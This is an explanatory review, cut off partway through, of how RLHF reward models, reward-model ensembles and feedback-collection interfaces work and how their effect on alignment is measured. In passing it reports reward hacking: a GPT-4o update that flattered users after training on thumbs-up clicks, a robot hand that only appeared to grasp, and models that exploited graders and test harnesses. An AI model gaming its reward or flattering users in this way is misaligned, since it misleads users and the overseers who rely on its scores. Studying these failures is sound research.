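# Reward-Model Ensembles and Human Feedback Interfaces: How They Gather and Combine Diverse Feedback, and Whether They Improve Alignment

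## How feedback becomes a reward, and how the result is judged

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Developers use it for goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. The usual example is helpfulness, which no programmer can define in code, although most people can say which of two answers is more helpful. Developers collect many such judgments from people called *annotators*, fit a *reward model* that predicts the judgments, and train the AI system, called the *policy*, to score well on those predictions.

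The policy is trained on scores from a reward model, which approximates annotators' judgments from limited data. Two kinds of tool are meant to improve that approximation. Interfaces let annotators give more kinds of feedback or give it more accurately, and ensembles combine several reward models instead of relying on one. It is hard to establish whether either makes the trained system better, because researchers often measure intermediate results rather than the system's behaviour.

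### From comparisons to a trained policy

The process usually starts with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. The model produces two or more outputs for each prompt, and an annotator compares them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes scales of five or eight steps that run from a strong preference for one output to a strong preference for the other. Developers then usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which output the annotator preferred. That output may still be wrong, because the annotator only judged it better than the other.

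To build the reward model, developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and an output into one number, the score. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If two outputs have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

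Suppose the scores are 2.0 and 1.0. Then e^−1 is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or 0.73, so the first output should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Training adjusts the model to make −log P small for the choices that annotators made. Here the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked the first output and 1.31 if they picked the second, so a surprising label changes the model more than an expected one. As Lambert points out, only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same 73%. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and combining scores from several reward models requires first putting them on a common scale.

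The formula also assumes that each output has one fixed strength and that people's choices vary around it. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, lists several ways real preferences break these assumptions. They drift while people are labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular when the choice is complex, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They also have several dimensions, which a single score reduces to one.

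The simplest way to use the reward model is *best-of-n*, which draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's outputs, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters in small steps to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Developers usually add a *KL penalty*, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from its starting point, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) writes the penalized reward as R − β log(p/p₀), where R is the reward model's score, p is the output's probability under the current policy and p₀ is its probability at the start. With β at 0.05, an output that has become 100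 times more likely loses 0.05 × 4.6, or 0.23 points of reward. Best-of-n also moves the distribution, by an amount that depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000, so each further step of optimization takes far more computing than the last. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 processors to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

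### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

Optimizing against a learned reward tends to help at first, but later the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. This is called *overoptimization*. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of its training task, whereas an overoptimized policy still scores well on new prompts, but the score no longer reflects what people want. Lambert's example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025, with a training reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Offline benchmarks had looked good and users in A/B tests had preferred the updated model, but it endorsed nearly anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew it after three days.

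Tracing such a curve with human annotators would require new judgments at every stage of training, which is very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a simulated annotator, a program that gives feedback in a person's place. This was an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the *gold reward model*, whose scores they treated as the truth. For 100,000 pairs of outputs, it always marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They optimized against the smaller models only and tracked the gold score.

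The small models' scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell along a predictable curve. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the gold score under best-of-n follows d(a − bd), where a and b depend on the reward model. This parabola peaks at d = a/2b, and at d = a/b the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using runs with n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, d(a − b log d). Larger reward models and more data reduced the decline. The widely used KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, so it worked like stopping early, although the researchers suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings.

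Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Noise also plays a part, since picking the highest score partly means picking outputs that were scored too high by chance. But noise alone cannot explain the fall, because under simple assumptions it would shrink the real gain without reversing it.

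The gold design made overoptimization cheap to study, and much of the later work on ensembles uses it. It measures how far the reward model departs from its labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback only to *look* as if it were grasping a ball; a gold model trained on such feedback would score that behavior highly. The labels in Gao and colleagues' experiments were also free of noise. Coste and colleagues put agreement between real annotators at 60–75%, so they flipped a quarter of the labels in some of their own runs. A design from Anthropic, which Lambert describes, relies more directly on human judgments. It splits a set of human comparisons in half, trains one reward model on each half, optimizes a policy against the first model and scores it with the second. Any bias the annotators share would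 still affect both models.

### Learned rewards in 2026

Developers now use learned reward models alongside two other sources of reward, automatic checks and language-model judges. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends automatic checks wherever the task allows them. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on code. This needs few resources and gives the same result every time, and flattery in an answer doesn't affect the result. Learned rewards are still used for tasks without such a check, especially open-ended helpfulness, and many developers use a language model as the judge for these tasks. The judge receives instructions, a prompt and some outputs, and writes a verdict; a model trained for this job is called a *generative reward model*. Policies can overoptimize against judges too.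 In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against ordinary judges got higher and higher scores from the training judge, but their scores from a gold judge eventually fell, as in the work of Gao and colleagues. Policies trained against judges that reason before the verdict scored very high with the gold judge, which was itself a model. Automatic checks can also fail, and Lambert describes models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much human feedback still goes into the leading models.

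### Three meanings of "diverse feedback"

The phrase can refer to the *feedback type*, the form that a judgment takes. Besides comparisons, annotators can give ratings, corrections, demonstrations, written comments or marks on single words. A comparison between two outputs carries at most one bit of information, while a comment can explain what went wrong. *EnGRICH* (2026), for instance, uses written human critiques to train generative reward models.

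Diversity can also refer to the people giving feedback. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, assembled 16,038 comparisons from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The prompts span more than 121 languages. However, a single reward model fitted to pooled votes predicts something like the typical voter's preference, so having varied voters does not by itself make the reward reflect their differences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) instead tests reward models against individual preferences.

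Finally, work on ensembles uses diversity among the reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five on identical data, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. An ensemble like this may be trained on one person's ratings, and a platform that accepts six types of feedback may have only three engineers as users. Evidence that one kind of diversity helps therefore doesn't show that the others do.

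### Where to measure the effect

Researchers can check a tool at four points between the annotator and the finished system.

| Measure | What it checks | Source of the "truth" |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | Whether annotators' labels are right | Experts, known answers, or a simulated task |
| Reward-model accuracy | Whether the reward model ranks pairs of outputs correctly | Labels kept out of its training |
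| Gold or simulator score | Whether the trained policy's behaviour is good | A gold reward model, or the known reward of a simulated task |
| People's judgment | Whether people prefer the trained policy | Fresh human votes |

*Alignment quality* is how well the trained policy does what the relevant people want, and only those people's judgment is direct evidence of it. Their judgment can still mislead when votes reflect a first impression, as they did in the A/B tests of GPT-4o.

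A gain at one of these points may not carry over to the next. Better labels may not produce a better reward model if there are too few of them. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, reward models of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even though every label was correct by definition. The labels may also be for the wrong outputs. Lambert stresses that comparisons work best when the outputs come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models differ in how they write.

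A more accurate reward model may not produce a better policy. Accuracy measures how often the model ranks a pair of outputs correctly, not how far apart it scores them. A reward model could rank every output correctly but give nearly equal scores to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce. Its accuracy would be perfect, yet reinforcement learning would improve the policy very slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance in the scores of the policy's outputs. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum training time is ten times longer. Because this variance also depends on the policy, a reward model that improves one policy quickly can barely improve another.

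Experiments find that a reward model's accuracy is correlated with the quality of the resulting policy, but only loosely. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. Accuracy correlated with policy quality at 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.64 under PPO, and reward models of similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a larger gap between the two methods. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.87 with best-of-n results on other tasks. In 17 PPO runs, however, reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some top-scoring models failed to help because they came from a different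 model lineage than the policy. A tool that works under best-of-n may therefore still fail under PPO.

Work on generative reward models supports the same conclusion. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.366 between accuracy on one benchmark and performance after RLHF, compared with 0.947 for a score that also accounts for the judge's reasoning. A partial explanation in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) is that accuracy treats every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some do no damage in training and a few even help. Measures that account for these differences usually predict performance after training better, but sometimes still poorly. Which judge looks better also depends on when training stops. In one comparison in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained against a specially trained judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 but had dropped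 to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained against an off-the-shelf judge was at 542.

Model judges and people can also differ about the finished policy. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses both to compare a trained policy with its starting point. By majority vote, four language-model judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3% of cases and the original in 13.3%. People also preferred the trained policy, but by a smaller margin (50.7% to 8.7%) and with many more ties. The test was small, and the annotators were not experts.

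Researchers can credit a change in the policy to the reward model only if they hold everything else fixed. The *EnGRICH* experiments use the same prompts, starting policy and settings in every run, and evaluators independent of the reward models. Frick and colleagues also varied only the reward model, and had people judge the results. They used nine popular reward models to pick better and worse answers to the same 8,000 prompts, then trained nine copies of one language model, each on the pairs from one reward model. They put the copies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 blind votes. The best copy was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. Four of the nine were rated slightly below the original, within the margin of error, and one of those four had learned from the largest reward model in the test, with 340 billion parameters.

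Accuracy on human comparisons was the best single predictor of these ratings. Scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the ratings. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average did, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit any weak spot. These findings rest on nine reward models and one base model. Frick and colleagues didn't test more because of the cost, which is also why Gao and colleagues used a gold model instead of people.

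## Configurable platforms for collecting several kinds of feedback

Most software for collecting human feedback records only comparisons. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) reviews six interfaces, including DxHF and interactive groupwise comparison, which change how people compare outputs. All six convert the annotator's answers into pairwise preferences. A *configurable interface* instead lets researchers turn feedback types and display elements on or off. They can ask one group of annotators for ratings and another for corrections, keep everything else the same, and see which group's feedback gives the better reward.

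Two research groups built such platforms, RLHF-Blender and Uni-RLHF, at about the same time. Both are for agents that play games or control simulated robots and vehicles, so annotators judge recorded behaviour instead of text. An *episode* is one attempt at a task from start to finish, a *segment* is a stretch of an episode, and a *state* is the situation at a single step. The reward model usually scores each step, and the sum of these scores over a segment replaces r₁ or r₂ in the Bradley-Terry formula.

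### How RLHF-Blender turns an episode into a label

In *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023), a sampler first chooses which episodes to show annotators. It can choose at random, move gradually from poor to skilled behaviour to imitate the progress of training, or look for episodes on which the reward model makes large errors. Researchers can also switch methods partway through a session, or let annotators browse the recordings and choose for themselves.

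Annotators then respond through up to five interactions. They rate an episode with a slider, which researchers can set to two values or a finer scale. They rank episodes by dragging them into order; with only two episodes, this is an ordinary comparison. To correct an episode, they select a step and enter a better action. They can also demonstrate the task from scratch, or brush over part of the image to mark it as important or unimportant. Demonstrations need task-specific controls, and people may be unable to give them in some continuous control tasks. Researchers can also add other panels, such as one showing a running estimate of the quality of the annotator's feedback.

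A translator converts each response into a common format and links it to the steps it concerns. The reward-model code reads this format, and researchers choose a loss that suits the feedback, such as squared error for ratings or the pairwise loss for comparisons. If they collect several types of feedback, they can train one reward model on several losses at once, or train an ensemble with one model per type and combine the scores by weighting or voting.

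In online mode, the agent and the reward model learn while the annotator works, and the sampler draws on the agent's latest behaviour. This takes careful synchronization, so Metz and colleagues prefer offline mode, in which annotators judge episodes recorded earlier, ideally from agents of different skill levels. If those episodes have a known reward, researchers can check the annotators' answers against it.

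### A common encoding for different judgments

The common format describes every piece of feedback along six dimensions:

- **Granularity** is the amount of behaviour the feedback covers.
- **Actuality** separates behaviour the annotator observed from new behaviour the annotator generated.
- **Relation** separates a judgment of one thing from a judgment relative to something else.
- **Content** separates particular states and actions from general features, such as holding a key.
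- **Intent** is what the annotator wants to do: evaluate, instruct or describe. Some feedback has no intent.
- **Expression** separates deliberate input from implicit signals such as gaze.

Suppose a simulated robot has to fetch a key. In episode 12 it makes an unnecessary turn at step 7, and in episode 15 it goes straight to the key. An annotator ranks episode 15 above episode 12, then goes back to episode 12 and replaces the turn with a step forward. The two judgments could look like this:

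| Dimension | Comparison of episodes 12 and 15 | Correction of episode 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Episode | State |
| Actuality | Observed | Generated |
| Relation | Relative | Absolute |
| Content | Instance | Instance |
| Intent | Evaluate | Instruct |
| Expression | Explicit | Explicit |

Each record also holds the judgment, a reference to the behaviour being judged, and metadata such as the time and the annotator's ID. The comparison refers to both episodes and gives their ranks, 2 and 1. The correction refers to step 7 of episode 12 and gives the better action, with an optional score for that action.

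Researchers can train the same reward model on both records by turning the correction into a comparison in which the corrected behaviour is preferred to the original. The model then learns that episode 12 was worse than both episode 15 and the corrected version of episode 12. Only the correction shows where the robot went wrong, and neither label shows whether episode 15 is better than the corrected episode 12.

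The correction above could also be encoded as relative, since it implies that the new action is better than the old one. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) interpret corrections this way in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. Two teams could therefore store the same correction differently, and they would have to agree on conventions before pooling their data. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) later extended the six dimensions to nine, adding, for example, the number of options the annotator chooses from.

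### Factors that may affect feedback quality

RLHF-Blender is mainly for studying why some feedback is better than other feedback. Metz and colleagues list six factors. Researchers can directly separate the effects of three: the feedback type, the task, and the agent's stage of training. The annotator's personality (tolerance for frustration, for instance), the annotator's knowledge of the task, and the effort the feedback requires are harder to separate from one another.

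Many methods reduce all of this to a single number, β, which represents how reliably people choose the better option. In the Bradley-Terry formula, β multiplies the difference between the two options' scores. When the scores differ by 1, people choose the better option 73% of the time if β is 1, as in the basic formula, and 95% of the time if β is 3. If β is 0, they choose at random. Researchers mostly assume a value for β, especially when they simulate annotators.

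Metz and colleagues propose estimating β from real people as a weighted sum with one term per factor. To isolate one factor, a study would have to hold it fixed and average over the others, which they concede is generally infeasible as the number of factors grows. They also suggest checking annotators throughout a session by mixing in episodes with a known reward or repeating earlier questions to see whether the answers change.

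These are proposals for studies. The 2023 paper reports no experiment with annotators, and Metz and colleagues write that they had not yet fully evaluated the system, for example in a large user study. No study with real participants appears to have been published since. Neither Metz's list of publications, whose latest entry is from 2025, nor the current documentation for RLHF-Blender includes one, although the software now supports Atari games, grid worlds, simulated robots and driving. In their 2025 experiments on six feedback types, Metz and colleagues simulated all the feedback and left real annotators to future work.

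Such gaps are common in this field. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 on anyone but themselves. In the paper's own study, eight participants rated recorded behaviour. Some put only one clip into certain rating categories, which gives a reward model very little data for learning those categories. A study using RLHF-Blender could show whether such habits depend on the task or on the person.

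### Uni-RLHF and its crowd labels

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built *Uni-RLHF*, a platform with a similar sampler, interface and translator, and did use it to collect feedback from people. It supports five types of feedback. Its ratings, comparisons and marking of image regions overlap with RLHF-Blender, but Uni-RLHF doesn't support corrections or demonstrations.

| Feedback type | What the annotator does | Real data reported |
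|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Chooses the better of two clips, or calls them equal | 2,000 comparisons for each of 29 tasks |
| Attribute | Compares two clips on each of several properties, such as speed | 4,000 pairs of clips for one walking robot |
| Keypoint | Marks the important moments in a clip | Labels for two maze tasks, amount unstated |
| Evaluative | Rates a clip as good, average or bad | None |
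| Visual | Marks the objects that matter in an image | None |

In one summary of the project, Yuan and colleagues put the collection at 15 million annotations, counting time steps in the clips. The comparative and attribute datasets together contain 62,000 pairs of clips, and each clip lasts between two and about four seconds.

About 100 paid workers with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics supplied the labels. For each task, they received a description, rules for judging, and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. For the Atari games, the researchers also asked them to play for at least ten minutes first. The researchers mixed in some clips with expert labels and discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold. They also looked for common mistakes and revised the task descriptions.

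To test this procedure, experts labelled 300 segments of a driving task in which a car turns left at a junction. Five crowdworkers then labelled 100 each under three conditions: with the description alone, with the examples added, and with the filter added as well. Accuracy rose at each stage, reaching 98% agreement with the experts.

Part of this agreement comes from the filter, which removes work that disagrees with the experts. The instructions also leave little to judgment. A car that reaches the end beats one that doesn't, a car that collides or leaves the road loses to one that does neither, and otherwise the faster car wins unless the difference is under 0.2 metres per second. The 98% agreement therefore shows that untrained people can apply clear rules accurately. Agreement may well be lower on a question such as which of two robots walks more like a human.

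### Crowd labels compared with scripted labels

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether crowd labels could replace scripted ones, which a program produces by always preferring the clip with the higher task reward. They trained a reward model on each kind of label and used each model to score a fixed set of recorded behaviour. They trained policies on these scored recordings by *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the policy learns without new attempts at the task. For comparison, they also trained policies on the task's hand-designed reward.

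The table gives the average scores for Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), the most consistent of the three offline algorithms. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. The reward model was either a simple neural network or a transformer, which can take earlier steps into account.

| Tasks | Task reward | Scripted, simple | Crowd, simple | Scripted, transformer | Crowd, transformer |
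|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot locomotion | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Maze navigation | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| Robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |

With IQL, crowd labels scored slightly lower than scripted labels in every row. The robot-hand average includes three datasets that the paper does not list as crowd-labelled. Across all three algorithms, crowd labels gave the higher average in six of nine cases with the transformer reward model, but in only one of nine with the simple network. The largest loss was on locomotion with TD3BC and the simple network, where the average fell from 74.8 with scripted labels to 51.9 with crowd labels. Yuan and colleagues conclude that crowd labels are competitive with scripted labels in most environments, which fits the transformer results better than the others.

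Crowd labels led to higher scores than scripted labels in all five Atari games, although in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. In Breakout, the policy trained on crowd labels scored 33.5, compared with 3.0 for the one trained on scripted labels and 79.9 for the one trained on the game's own reward. On three driving tasks, the average success rate was 71% with crowd labels, 63% with scripted labels and 70% with a hand-designed reward that combined eight terms. Most of the gain over scripted labels came from the left-turn task, where success rose from 52% to 70%. Each result is based on three training runs.

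Yuan and colleagues suggest that people can judge a whole clip flexibly, whereas scripted labels are shortsighted. The driving results may have a simpler explanation. The annotators' first rule was to prefer the car that reached its destination, which is close to what the researchers' success rate measured. A script that applied the same rules might have done equally well.

### What the policy scores can establish

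A high policy score is weak evidence that the labels were good. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) reports that on many benchmark datasets, offline algorithms produce good policies even when the reward is zero everywhere or is the negative of the true reward. These algorithms avoid behaviour absent from the data, so if the data contain mostly sensible behaviour, the policy tends to be sensible too. Yuan and colleagues compared crowd labels with scripted labels and the task reward, but not with a meaningless reward, which would have shown how much the labels contributed.

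One of their results also shows how much the algorithm can matter. On expert recordings of a robot hand turning a pen, the algorithm Conservative Q-Learning scored −1.4 with the task's own reward and 138 with a reward learned from scripted labels. Those labels were derived from the task's reward and contained less information than it did, so better information cannot explain the higher score.

The scores can also treat human judgment as error, because most tasks are scored with the original task reward. Yuan and colleagues told annotators to mark down a robot that was slipping or about to fall, even if it had travelled farther than the other one. In a study with five volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most labellers preferred the clip with the lower true reward in some comparisons because the higher-scoring behaviour looked clumsy or indirect, even though the interface displayed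 the rewards. A policy that learned this preference might please people more but get a lower benchmark score. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation still relies on predefined rewards, which may not exist in real applications.

People judged a trained policy in only one small test. The policy controlled a walking robot and had been trained with attribute feedback so that the robot's speed, stride, torso height and resemblance to a human could be adjusted. Five people watched three videos with resemblance set to low, medium and high. All five identified the most human-like video, and four identified the least human-like. This is direct evidence that the policy had learned something people recognize, although it comes from three videos of one robot. In another demonstration, a simulated walker learned from 200 human comparisons to do repeated front flips, a behaviour that is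 hard to write a reward for. The evidence for this is a set of videos without a comparison group.

No experiment on either platform has yet shown that collecting several feedback types from people produces a better policy than collecting comparisons alone. The closest test used keypoint feedback, which raised the score on a medium-sized maze from 59.5 to 131.7 and on a large one from 97.1 to 150.6. The baseline was the same algorithm without keypoints, so the experiment doesn't show whether comparisons would have helped as much. Other researchers have reused the Uni-RLHF labels, for example in *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which makes it easier to compare learning methods on the same human data. Those datasets can't show which feedback type works best, because no task in them has more than one type. Yuan and colleagues list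 comparing feedback types as future work.

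## Interfaces that change how people compare outputs

An interface can also improve feedback by making comparisons easier or more consistent, without adding new types of feedback. Researchers have split answers into smaller pieces, let annotators compare groups of outputs, and taught annotators to judge by the rule that the learning algorithm assumes they use.

### Splitting answers into claims

To compare two long answers, annotators have to read both, remember what each contains and find the differences. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that does part of this work. GPT-4 first splits every sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information. If an answer says an actor wrote and directed two short films, one claim says that he wrote them and another that he directed them. The researchers instruct GPT-4 to reuse the original wording, but it occasionally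 adds or changes words.

A second model scores each claim's relevance to the conversation from 0 to 1, and the interface shows less relevant claims in lighter grey. Lines labelled with a keyword connect claims that have similar meanings in the two answers. When annotators point at a claim, the interface highlights its counterpart in the other answer. They can also sort the claims by relevance, or hide them and read the plain answers.

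Shi and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated annotators. A language model rated the helpfulness of either whole answers or single claims, and the simulated annotator chose between the total scores with reliability β. When β was below 2, every claim-based version was more accurate than the whole-answer version. The researchers take this as evidence that splitting answers into claims helps most when people are unsure, but part of the gain may come from how the scores are calculated. A whole answer scores at most 1, whereas the paper's formulas add up the scores of all the claims, so two totals can differ by much more than 1. This larger gap makes the simulated choice less random even if the ratings are no better.

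The researchers then recruited 160 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Each person made five comparisons with DxHF and five with a plain side-by-side display. They chose the correct answer 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it, a gain of 4.7 percentage points, or about one more correct choice in every 20 comparisons. If the interfaces were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). Excluding people who rated their certainty at the maximum of 5, the gain among the remaining 138 participants was 6.4 points (p = 0.006). Judgments took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF, which raises the cost of each label.

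"Correct" here means matching the label in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. Crowdworkers produced those labels using a plain side-by-side display, the design DxHF is meant to improve. If DxHF helped someone notice an error that the original annotator had missed, their better judgment would be marked wrong. Both accuracy figures fall within the 60–75% that Coste and colleagues give for agreement between real annotators, so much higher scores may not be possible with labels like these.

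The study had many participants but only ten pairs of answers. Shi and colleagues excluded short answers, pairs of very different lengths and questions that required specialist knowledge. They asked participants only which answer was more helpful. They didn't train a reward model on the new labels, and ten pairs would have been far too few to do so.

In a further study, 36 people made three comparisons with each of three versions of DxHF. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the grey shading. Out of 108 judgments per version, the full interface therefore had only one more correct choice than the version without links and four more than the version without shading. Participants' ratings of usefulness differed more clearly, at 4.31, 3.94 and 3.81 in the same order (p = 0.02). All three versions kept the splitting, so the study can't separate its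 effect from that of the links and shading.

DxHF may also introduce errors. All annotators see the same shading, so if the relevance model underrates an important claim, many of them may overlook it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the models behind the interface could bias judgments, so they keep the original text available. They also consider DxHF poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence, which depend on the text as a whole. One participant warned that people might analyse the claims without ever forming an overall impression of the answer.

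*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) measured how annotators' working conditions affect a reward model. The same annotators labelled similar sets of comparisons under three conditions. Their labels raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also saw guidelines and a description of the task generated by a language model, and by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and leading language models. Better-informed annotators can therefore produce a better reward model. However, annotators who consult a language model may defer to it, so part of the largest gain may come from the model's judgment rather than theirs.

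### Comparing groups of behaviour

People can take in several short videos of a robot more quickly than several long texts. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents an interface that lets annotators compare whole groups of clips. The software treats each clip as a series of joint angles and positions, aligns clips that run at different speeds, and sorts them into nested clusters. A circular chart shows the clusters, with single clips on the inside and larger groups towards the outside.

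Annotators click on two groups of clips, watch them side by side and choose the group closer to the behaviour they want. Before choosing, they can remove a clip that doesn't fit or move it to the other group. Coloured lines on the chart mark earlier comparisons, and grey lines mark suggested new ones, where the predictions of an ensemble of three reward models differ.

The software then converts the choice into ordinary pairs. If an annotator prefers a group of four clips to a group of six, there are 24 possible pairs with one clip from each group. The software samples six of them, matching the size of the larger group, and uses every clip at least once. When Kompatscher and colleagues tried using all possible pairs, the policies often got stuck in mediocre behaviour. Even the sampled pairs can be wrong, because the annotator compared the groups, not the individual clips. The worst clip in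 the preferred group may be worse than the best clip in the other.

Exploring the chart is supposed to help mainly by making annotators' comparisons more varied. If they only mark standing as better than lying on the ground, a robot meant to walk may learn to stand still. They also need to compare less obvious cases, such as crawling forward and lying still.

Kompatscher and colleagues tested the method with simulated annotators on six control tasks, with five training runs per task. The annotators gave the same kind of noisy judgments but chose what to compare in different ways. The scores in the table are normalized so that the middle half of all results lies between 0 and 1.

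| Simulated annotator | How it chose what to compare | Average number of pairs | Gain over single pairs | Score with equal numbers of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | Suggestions from the reward models | 400 | – | 0.58 |
| Groups, suggested | Suggestions from the reward models | 1,209 | 41.3% (not significant) | 0.00 |
| Groups, explored | The groups' true returns | 690 | 69.34% (p = 0.009) | 0.92 |

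The paper's main result, a 69.34% higher return, comes entirely from simulated annotators. The one that "explored" could see the true return of every group (the total reward its behaviour earned) and used it to pick an even spread of comparisons from poor to good behaviour. Kompatscher and colleagues reason that people can recognize quality by looking through the clips, but people can't see exact returns. The gains also varied widely between tasks. The average return rose from 1,221 to 2,053 for a hopping robot, but only from 762 to 770 in a simple grid world.

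With equal numbers of pairs, exploring still scored higher than single pairs, but the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). Suggested groups scored significantly lower than single pairs (p = 0.04). A pair sampled from a group choice therefore seems less useful than a direct comparison, and groups make up for this only by producing more pairs. Exploring's remaining advantage came from choosing good comparisons, which the simulated annotator did using the true returns.

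A separate study tested the interface with ten people who had at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning. Each spent 21 minutes giving feedback on the hopping robot with the group interface and 21 minutes with single pairs. The group interface produced 86.7% more preferences, counted as sampled pairs. One choice can produce several of these pairs, so participants did not necessarily make more decisions. The error rate was 10.8% with groups and 12.8% with single pairs. The researchers told participants to favour the robot that moved farther to the right and to use height as a tiebreaker, so the error rate measures how well they applied a rule.

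Policies trained on the group feedback earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained on comparisons of single pairs, and did better in seven of the ten sessions. With so few participants, the difference is not statistically significant. It appears to be the source of the 60% improvement announced in *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a news item from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, which also mentions the limited number of participants. The experts found the group interface more efficient and useful but harder to use.

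Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 clips per round and doubt that the chart would work for the far larger range of outputs from a language model. With text, annotators can still produce several pairs in one judgment by ranking answers. Shi describes how annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers give 36 pairs. The pairs from a prompt are closely related, so OpenAI trained on all of them together to reduce overfitting.

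### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm assumes

A reward model can learn the wrong rewards even from careful judgments if people use a different rule from the one the algorithm assumes. Most algorithms assume that annotators comparing clips prefer the one with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. People may instead judge by *regret*, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. The regret of a single step is V(s) − Q(s, a), where V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) is the highest total it can expect if it takes action a there.

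Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this with a game in which a van drives across a grid. Each move costs 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50. Suppose that on one path the van collects three coins while driving away from the destination, for a total of 0, and on another it drives three cells straight towards the destination, for a total of −3. The first path has the higher partial return, but the second has the lower regret. An algorithm that assumes people compare paths by partial return would infer from a preference for the second path that coins are worth little.

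Researchers usually try to solve this by finding a formula that describes people better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make people's choices fit the formula. They taught all participants the point values and then compared three interventions with control groups:

- **Showing the numbers.** The interface displayed each path's partial return or regret. This requires the true reward, so it only tests whether people can be influenced at all.
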